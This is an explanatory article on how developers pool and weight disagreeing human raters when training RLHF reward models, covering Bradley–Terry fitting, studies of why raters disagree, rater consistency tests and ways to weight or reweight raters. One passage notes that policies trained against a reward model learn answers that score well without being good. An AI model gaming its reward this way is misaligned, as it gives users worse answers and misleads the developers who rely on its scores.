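# Weighting disagreeing human raters when training reward models on contested judgments

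## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or whether the model should have declined a request. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

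The people comparing responses often disagree, and carelessness is only part of the reason. They may want answers of different lengths, or disagree about whether the model should help with a borderline request. A contested judgment is a comparison on which careful people still split because they differ in values, tastes or reading of the task. Training still needs a signal from these comparisons, and any way of using them gives some weight to each person's view, even if the developer never thinks about how to set the weights.

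Raters are the people who do this judging. In a comparison, a rater picks the better of two candidate answers to the same prompt. The policy is the language model being trained.

### Collecting the comparisons

The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI made standard with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

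Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts four steps. The extra step is pooling, which comes between the judging and the reward model. When several raters have judged the same item, someone must combine their judgments, for instance by majority rule. Pooling is easy to overlook because a developer who pays for only one judgment per comparison has nothing to combine.

A rater reads a prompt and two answers side by side and marks a preference, most commonly on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that developers usually discard the finer grades and train on a binary label that records only which answer won. Both answers may be bad, in which case the label records which one the rater thought was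 less bad.

A single label is an imprecise measure of even the rater's own preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, collected 821 usable judgments from 87 participants on the five-point scale. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons.

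Most raters are paid workers whom developers hire through data vendors. The developer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. According to Lambert, a small contract, worth about half a million dollars, might run for six weeks. Ordinary users also supply comparisons: chat products sometimes show them two answers and have them pick the better one, and visitors to the public site Arena vote between answers from two anonymous models.

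### From choices to scores

Developers usually build the reward model out of the instruction-following language model from the first step, changed so that it reads a prompt with an answer and puts out one number, the reward $r$. The comparisons contain no numbers, only choices, so the fit needs an assumption that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

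$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these chances. Sun, Shen and Ton recount that people have used this formula since the 1950s to rate players and predict winners in board games and sports. RLHF treats the answers as players and each comparison as a match.

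To fit the model, developers minimize the negative log likelihood of the choices that raters made:

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The sum runs over all comparisons in the data. A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected answer's, in proportion to $1 - \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, so comparisons that the model predicts well barely change it, while those it predicts badly change it a lot.

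A reward model computes its score from an answer's text, so it can score answers that no rater has seen. It learns which features go with being preferred, such as length, tone, headings and the wording of a refusal. This makes the method useful, but it also makes contested judgments matter more, because a verdict on one refusal shifts the scores of refusals to other prompts.

Some recent reward models are generative, meaning they are language models that reason in writing about both answers before scoring them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies for the view that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones. NVIDIA trains them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the ranking and the helpfulness scores in the preference data. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the reward model can judge a pair of answers under several principles in turn,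 but only its overall scores are used to reward the policy.

### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model is trained, developers have the policy write several answers to each prompt, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy's parameters to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. NVIDIA used 16 answers per prompt for its latest Super model. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a policy trained against it for long enough tends to find answers that score well without being good. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that this tendency increases as policies become more capable. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

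Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself. An answer's reward is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving that answer and the starting model's. Someone still has to combine the raters' judgments, so Coyne extends nearly all of the analysis of RLHF to DPO.

### Where human comparisons enter in 2026

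Much of a model's later training now needs no human raters. For code and mathematics, developers can reward the policy when a program passes its tests or an answer is correct. They use human comparisons for tasks that can't be checked this way, and run the two kinds of training together. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA sends each of the policy's answers to either an automatic verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. It then trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The reward model compares each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from another open model, Google's Gemma 4. The final Super model learns by imitating this teacher and several specialists in other fields. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of imitation and 30% in the second.

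NVIDIA says the data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) included judgments it commissioned from paid raters (HelpSteer3), a subset of Arena users' votes, and synthetic safety data.

The largest closed developers disclose much less. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as part of post-training, without further detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions and data that vendors and professionals created, but does not mention comparisons. AI models now also make some of the judgments in place of people, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no one has released an open model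 together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

In public research sets, three to five raters usually judge each comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent raters per item and dropped items on which even the three closest raters were far apart. MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 comparisons, has four judgments on each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd workers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, collected 25 judgments per pair, but on only 500 pairs.

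Commercial developers probably collect fewer judgments per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of MultiPref's four judgments for each training comparison "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". That is a passing remark, not a survey result, but it fits what is known of product data, where only the user who gets the two answers judges them. If one judgment per comparison is the norm, most developers cannot tell from their own data which comparisons are contested.

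### A panel of ten raters

In an invented example, ten raters each judge the same forty comparisons. All ten agree on thirty of them. The other ten are contested. In each of these, answer A complies with the user's request and answer B refuses it, and the same seven raters prefer A while the same three prefer B. The 400 judgments therefore consist of 300 on the agreed comparisons and, on the contested ones, 70 for complying and 30 for refusing. Later comparisons of the methods use these same numbers.

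Every rater on this panel is careful and consistent. Real panels are messier, but they do have this type of dispute. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an older NVIDIA dataset, by cause. One category, "comply vs. refuse", made up 5% of the cases they examined in MultiPref and 4% of those in HelpSteer2. In one such case, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer was a refusal, and the other called the question fascinating and engaged with it.

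A single reward for each answer cannot match every rater's preference. If $r_A$ is higher than $r_B$, the scores contradict the three raters who prefer refusal. If $r_B$ is higher, they contradict the other seven. Equal scores imply indifference, but everyone on the panel has a preference.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap carries some of the missing information. A lead of 0.85 for A corresponds to a 70% chance that a rater picks A, which matches the panel's split. But the gap doesn't distinguish this panel from ten raters who all lean slightly towards A and each pick it seven times in ten. Everyone in that second group could live with a model that complies, while three people on the panel would object every time.

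The policy then discards most of what the gap did record. Suppose it complies with probability $p$ and refuses otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B = r_B + p\,(r_A - r_B),$$

which is a straight line in $p$. Whenever A has the higher reward, by 0.01 or by 10, the best choice is $p = 1$: comply always. The penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this, but the pull is all in one direction. A seven-to-three split among people becomes a policy that aims at ten to nothing.

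Trained reward models don't accurately reflect how divided raters are. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pooled HelpSteer2 ratings, in which raters had scored each answer from 1 to 5, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 where most raters had called a tie. So the model treated strong disagreements more like clear wins than like ties. The researchers also trained models on raters' individual judgments instead of pooling them, and those models also favoured one side of a dispute about as strongly as they favoured an agreed winner.

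Collecting only one judgment per comparison would not avoid any of this. If each contested item on the panel went to one randomly chosen rater, about seven of the ten labels would favour complying and three would favour refusing. The loss function would then pool the labels across items, even though nobody had chosen a rule for pooling them.

The rules that people have proposed or used, in the order in which they come up below, are these:

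- Majority vote gives each comparison the label that more of its raters chose.
- Averaging replaces the winner-takes-all label with a soft label, a target equal to the share of raters who preferred an answer, such as 0.7.
- Keeping every label makes each rater's judgment a training example of its own.
- Agreement-based weights give a rater more influence the more often that rater matches the consensus inferred from all raters.
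- Performance weights come from test questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the respondent does not, as in the Classical Model that Roger Cooke developed for weighting experts in risk studies.
- A distributional reward model predicts a spread of rewards for each answer in place of one number.

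## Finding out why raters disagree

When three raters out of ten prefer a refusal, they may have misclicked, skimmed the answers, or read the instructions differently from the other seven. They may have no settled opinion and choose differently next week. Or they may believe that the model should refuse. The vote count is the same in every case, but the right response depends on the cause. Developers can correct slips, rewrite unclear instructions and rely less on opinions that keep changing. Those fixes don't resolve a difference of values, so someone has to decide whose judgment counts. A developer who weights raters without knowing why they disagree risks treating a difference of values as a mistake, or the reverse.

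*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, groups the causes into the data (an ambiguous text), the task (a confusing question or interface) and the raters (their backgrounds, tastes and errors). In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) count a label as an error if the rater's reason for it is invalid, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction, and as legitimate variation otherwise. Better training, guidelines and interfaces can reduce errors. The paper argues that developers should preserve legitimate variation.

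### What raters disagree about

The most detailed evidence on preference data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined individual raters' judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, raters chose the better answer or a tie, and marked whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap on the five-point scale as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that NVIDIA had left out of its original release of HelpSteer2.

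A pair of answers counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. Raters had significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers drew up ten categories of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently coded another 50 pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

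| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
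| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Much of this disagreement is about length and format rather than moral questions. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Careful people can disagree about that indefinitely, but a user who gets the wrong length can ask again. These disputes still matter for weighting because they are so common. If a developer estimates one weight per rater from all the data, that weight will mostly reflect tastes in length and format, but it will also apply to judgments about refusals.

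How much raters disagree about moral questions depends on which prompts a developer collects. Disputes over safety and refusals are common in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, but rare in HelpSteer2. Even in MultiPref, raters disagreed more often about how to refuse than about whether to refuse.

Some disagreements reveal almost nothing about the raters. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had three people sort 150 pairs of answers from six datasets. In 26 pairs, the two answers were near paraphrases, which leaves raters little to base a preference on. In 106 pairs, the prompt had more than one correct answer.

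Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, with factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts contributing to over 75% of cases. The data don't quite support Xu and colleagues' inference that pure rater error accounts for less than 25%. The table's "errors" row counts mistakes in the model's answers, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, and no row covers careless clicks. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves, and because almost any two answers differ in length or format, a coder can nearly always find a plausible reason for a split, even when the split is random. The coders agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

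### Whether raters agree with themselves

Asking the same person again gives more direct evidence of random choice. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called the answer they picked "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

A simple calculation shows how much disagreement this could cause. Suppose that each person has a favoured answer and picks it with a fixed chance $q$, leaving ties aside. The chance of picking the same side twice is

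$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.68 when $q = 0.8$. Now take four such people who all favour the same answer. They are unanimous with probability $0.8^4 + 0.2^4 \approx 0.41$, so they split on 59% of comparisons without differing in taste at all. That is more than the 39% of pairs that diverge in MultiPref. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 39% leaves out pairs with only slight preferences and the 68% comes from ten people. But ordinary wavering could clearly produce a lot of the disagreement that a coder would put down to taste.

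Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before asking how to combine them. They draw on survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They sort ratings into four kinds, each with its own remedy:

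- A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no opinion. Developers should drop it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is a judgment that someone puts together on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Developers should ask the question better and interpret the answer with caution.
- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention, and the remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
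- A genuine preference is fit for training. If genuine preferences conflict, methods for representing disagreement apply.

Their evidence from repeated items comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person had given the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. When a model replied to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one person scored the reply at 10, 50 and 100. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

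These cases show that raters can be wildly inconsistent, but they don't show how often, because the researchers chose them for their inconsistency. A broader count found gaps of 15 points or more in 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs, or 20%. But only 65 of those 136 pairs contained the same answer both times, and different answers may deserve different scores. The classification is also partly circular, because the coders treated greetings, thanks and similar content as a sign that no real preference was plausible, then classified all 18 inconsistencies on such content as non-attitudes. Someone who uses a 100-point scale loosely might also still make the same choice every time when comparing two answers side by side.

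For reworded items, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The prompts included seven similar pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent, and on those, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed worse, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one 8% of the time.

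A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of the decisions are debatable. In a pair about self-injury, the researcher counted a clause about wanting to avoid the risks as a real difference, but in a pair about software security, they counted a clause about not exploiting the weaknesses as only a difference in wording.

### Does inconsistency lean one way?

Random inconsistency would partly average out over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues claim that it doesn't, because inconsistent raters are also more permissive. They measured inconsistency with a ratio, computed for each rater $a$ and each theme $t$, such as privacy or child harm:

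$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of an equally large random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A rater's ratio correlated with their average harm rating at −0.65. Raters in the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so developers could not use them to screen raters in advance.

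However, this ratio compares one person's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, so it does not measure whether people repeat their judgments. Li and colleagues built their prompts to run from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who rates three privacy prompts at 10, 50 and 90 because they differ in severity could get a high ratio and still give the same ratings next month. Someone who considers every request that touches on privacy dangerous would get a low ratio. So the correlation may mean only that people who judge by topic are stricter than people who judge case by case, which would be no reason to discount either group.

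The paper's best-known figure should also be read with caution. According to its abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The simulation repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Removing any half of the raters would flip some close verdicts, so even the 11% should be compared with the result of removing a random half.

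Ghafouri and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that a richer statistical model of noise could account for these inconsistencies. They answer that a response with no information needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that ordinary noise models don't handle errors that lean one way well. Only the second point depends on the disputed ratio. They answer the suggestion that raters were just inattentive by noting that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. They accept that nobody knows how common the problem is in real training data, and say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

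### Weighting raters by self-consistency

Their proposal for weighting is to multiply each rater's part of the training loss by a reliability score:

$$L = \sum_a w_a L_a$$

Here $L_a$ is the loss on rater $a$'s judgments, and $w_a$ summarizes how often that rater gives the same judgment when an item is shown again unchanged, reworded, or in a different order. $w_a$ could be the average result across these tests or the worst one.

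Because the score compares raters only with themselves, holding a minority view doesn't lower anyone's weight. But raters can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would pass every repeat test and get full weight.

The scores are also imprecise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. If a rater's true repeat rate is 80%, the rate measured on 20 items has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and about one in five such raters would score 70% or lower by chance. Repeated items are therefore better for spotting people who answer almost at random than for ranking everyone else.

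### A procedure for diagnosis

Five checks, used together, can narrow down the cause of a disagreement. They need planning before data collection starts, because most preference datasets contain hardly any repeated items.

One way to investigate disagreement is to have each rater judge a small share of comparisons twice, without seeing the earlier choice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, in a later session or after at least 20 others. They estimate that adding 5% to a job of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each would cost $250. A reversed choice can come from carelessness or wavering, and the repeat doesn't show which. Repeats also don't catch a consistent misreading of the instructions or any other fixed habit. The number of items each rater judges limits precision as well. HelpSteer2's raters judged about 75 examples each, so an 8% repeat rate would give six repeats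 per person, enough to describe the whole pool but not an individual. MultiPref's raters averaged 225 examples, which would allow up to 18 repeats.

**Rewording some items** tests whether raters are reacting to the wording. Each rater judges two versions of a prompt that make the same request in different words, and a large gap between the two judgments suggests that the wording is affecting them. The versions may not be equivalent, so several people should check them before the test. Giving each version to different raters is cheaper, but then differences between the raters could also cause a gap.

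**Swapping the order** means showing a rater the same two answers again with left and right exchanged, to test whether position affects the choice. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, considers a judge stable if it reverses every choice between A and B after the swap and leaves ties as ties. The eight AI judges it tested failed 31% of the time on average, so developers who replace raters with AI judges need this check too. Human raters sometimes change their preference when they see any pair again, even in the same order. A swap therefore suggests an order effect only if they change their preference more often than they do when the pair is repeated unswapped.

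Raters can be perfectly consistent and still disagree because they are answering different questions. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Repeating a comparison or swapping the order of the responses can't reveal this, but asking raters to explain their choices in a sentence often will. However, people can also write a plausible reason for a careless choice.

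Raters' reasons are more useful if the raters review them later. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset in which four people labelled whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. Two months later, the same people judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, differences between items mattered most, with a variance of 0.55 against 0.09 for differences between people. When they counted only labels that raters had given themselves and later rejected, the variance between items fell to almost zero and the variance between people was 1.41. The definition of error therefore affects whether the same labels suggest hard items or unreliable people. With only four raters, the estimates for people are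 rough.

**One test is whether the same people keep dissenting together.** Random errors should be spread over the pool, while shared values should repeatedly put the same raters on the same side. Chew and colleagues test for this by modeling the chance that one rater accepts another's label, which depends on the item, each of the two raters, and their pairing. If items account for most of the variation, everyone is struggling with the same hard cases. If pairings account for a lot of it, the pool contains camps of raters who regularly accept each other's reasoning.

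Raters can cluster because they share habits, so a cluster doesn't prove a difference of values. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the same four raters consistently differed in how often they used each label, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one rater supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Leaving that many blank can make a rater appear to disagree with the others even when they don't.

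The test also requires knowing who rated each item, and raters must have enough items in common. If items had been assigned at random, two of MultiPref's 189 raters would share about three comparisons, and two of HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters would usually share none. Demographic data is a poor substitute for this overlap. Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits.

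### The example panel

On the example panel, the same three raters prefer the refusal in all ten contested comparisons. Suppose instead that each comparison had drawn its three dissenters at random. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, so the chance that all ten comparisons would have the same three is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{120}\right)^{9} \approx 2 \times 10^{-19}.$$

The thirty agreed comparisons also count against random error, because careless raters would have slipped on some of those too.

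A developer who kept only the vote counts couldn't tell a stable minority from ten raters who each waver now and then, because both could produce the same counts. To identify the minority, the developer also needs to know which rater cast each vote.

Clustering leaves several explanations open. Refusals tend to be short, so the three may simply prefer short answers. The developer can check whether they chose the longer answer in some of the thirty agreed comparisons. If they did, length is unlikely to be the only reason. The three may also have read the instructions as requiring a refusal, in which case the developer should clarify the instructions and collect the ten comparisons again. But suppose the three write that these requests are too dangerous to help with, and the other seven write that the danger is small and the requests are legitimate. Then the disagreement is about values, or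 at least about how much risk is acceptable, and more careful rating won't remove it.

Self-consistency weights wouldn't remove it either. Everyone on the panel repeats their choices perfectly, so everyone gets the same weight and the split stays at 70 to 30. Even a large difference in consistency would change little. If the three repeated their choices 90% of the time and the seven only 70%, the weighted share for refusing would be

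$$\frac{3 \times 0.9}{3 \times 0.9 + 7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36,$$

and complying would still win every contested comparison.

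## Deciding whose judgment should count

The three raters on the example panel who prefer refusals work as carefully as the other seven, so the quality of their work is no reason to count them less. Any difference in weight should depend instead on what the developer wants the labels for. A company that wants to reproduce its own policy should give more weight to raters who understand that policy, but this understanding doesn't matter if the company wants to know what the public thinks.

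### Three roles for raters

Coyne argues that developers use raters in three different roles, usually without saying which.

In the first, extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. Raters should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can overrule labels they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing raters.

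In the second role, raters' labels are evidence that gives designers reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants in this category because the researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't screen them for agreement.

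In the third role, authority, raters settle a question as members of the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers think the decisions are wrong. A single rater does not have this authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

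Coyne says little about numerical weights, but each role favours some and rules out others.

| Purpose of the labels | Who should count more | Consequence for the example panel |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Raters who match the designers' own labels | If the designers would refuse, the three prevail |
| Evidence about a fact | Raters who are more often right | The side with the better record prevails, whatever its size |
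| Evidence about a community's opinion | Raters from groups that the panel underrepresents, or raters who are good at predicting the community's opinion | The 70–30 split is an estimate to correct |
| Authority | Nobody, once the panel is representative | Each person gets an equal say, and a voting rule decides |

For facts, a simple majority can be a good rule. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a seven-to-three vote favours the majority's answer by odds of $(0.6/0.4)^4 \approx 5$ to 1. But on the example panel, the same three people dissent in all ten contested comparisons, so the raters' judgments are not independent and the calculation doesn't apply.

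If raters' judgments count because raters have the authority to decide, majority rule needs a different defence. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule because those who lose one vote may win the next. This gives the three raters little reason to accept it, since they lose every contested comparison. Weighting raters by skill or self-consistency is also hard to justify here, since citizens don't lose part of their vote for being badly informed or changing their minds.

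### Objections to each role

Extension lets a few people at a company decide how a model treats everyone who uses it. Coyne calls this a risk of elitism and paternalism. Designers also learn little from their raters under this approach, because they treat disagreement with themselves as error. But extension makes clear who is responsible for the model's behaviour, which Coyne thinks may be worth preserving. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their own products respond to users.

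Treating labels as evidence assumes there is a fact for them to be evidence of, and there may not be one. Coyne rejects treating them this way on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no objective or social standard provides an answer. A community's opinion is a fact, but knowing it doesn't settle what a model should do. Most people in a community might be offended by something harmless, and a designer would still have to decide whether to defer to them.

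It is doubtful that raters have any authority. Nobody elected them, a vendor recruited them, and the developer writes their questions and can discard their answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies and then leave them alone, so a developer could do the same with a panel. That is possible, but hired crowd workers are rarely representative, and Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly agree to be bound. A company that claims to follow the public while keeping control can also appear to hand off responsibility that it still holds.

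### Separate questions for separate roles

Coyne mainly advises splitting rating into dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and pooling rule, instead of asking for one overall judgment. Tone can follow the designers' preferences. Judging medical accuracy requires evidence from people who know the subject, and judging offensiveness requires evidence about community standards. Coyne would leave political controversies to a representative panel, including whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a factual question, but whether the model should answer it is a separate decision, and Coyne wants democratic input on that decision.

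On the example panel, the developer could replace "Which answer is better?" with two questions. The first is how likely the request is to lead to harm, and experts should count more here because the answer depends on evidence. The second is how much risk is acceptable. The designers or the public should decide that, and expertise doesn't give anyone a larger say.

Instructions should be worded to fit the raters' role. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the extension role, while asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer suggests the authority role. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harmless to apply. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters agree so little.

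The roles that raters play can conflict. For example, a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the designers can't present the rest as a sample of the public. It is easier to treat raters' judgments as both evidence of the right answer and a source of authority. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because jurors are chosen at random.

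Splitting the task costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts in the final reward. Coyne answers that any single reward already contains such a weighting, and that developers can ask whether that weighting, too, should come from the designers, from evidence or from the public. This answer doesn't settle which source to use.

### Recruitment already sets weights

Anyone the developer doesn't recruit gets a weight of zero. If every judgment counts equally in training, a rater who judges 400 comparisons has four times the influence of one who judges 100.

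The effect of leaving people out depends on how differently they would have judged. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

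The abstract reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. The third column below converts them to probabilities, assuming a 50% chance that a member of the comparison group agrees that an answer has the quality.

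| Comparison | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing, against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women, toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Conservatives against liberals, emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black against White participants, emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |

The researchers estimated 70 such demographic effects. Seven were significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce three or four. The gender and ethnicity results in the table are fairly secure (p = 0.002 and p = 0.001), but the political result is weaker (p = 0.01).

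Ali and colleagues then tuned seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the models' answers. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models tuned on men's. GPT-4o-mini also marked whether each answer showed emotional awareness. The share that did was 4.9 percentage points higher after tuning on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after tuning on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

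So the choice of raters did change the models, though modestly. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with no tuning, about seven times the gap between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings. (The same study's comparison of pooling rules comes up under majority vote.)

GPT-4o-mini scored the models' emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to that of liberal and White raters. The scores therefore don't establish that training on these raters' judgments makes models more emotionally aware. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't rule out a standard closer to these raters' own.

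Trained reward models also match some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares survey answers with the scores reward models give each possible answer, and finds that the order of demographic groups, from best matched to worst, is similar across models. Either similar rater pools or similar pretraining text could explain this.

### Reweighting to match a population

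Survey researchers often have samples that don't match the population, and they correct them with weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the same correction to raters. Each member of group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the panel}}.$$

Suppose a group makes up half the population, but its only members on the example panel are the three dissenters. Each dissenter gets a weight of $0.5/0.3 \approx 1.67$, and each of the other seven raters gets $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$. Both sides then have a total weight of 5, so the 70–30 split becomes 50–50.

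In the Bradley–Terry model, the lead of complying over refusing falls from 0.85 to zero. The reward then favours neither response to these requests, so the policy should stay close to the starting model's behaviour. But if the group were 55% of the population, refusing would lead by 0.2, and training would push the policy towards refusing every time. A small error in the population figure can therefore reverse what the model learns to do.

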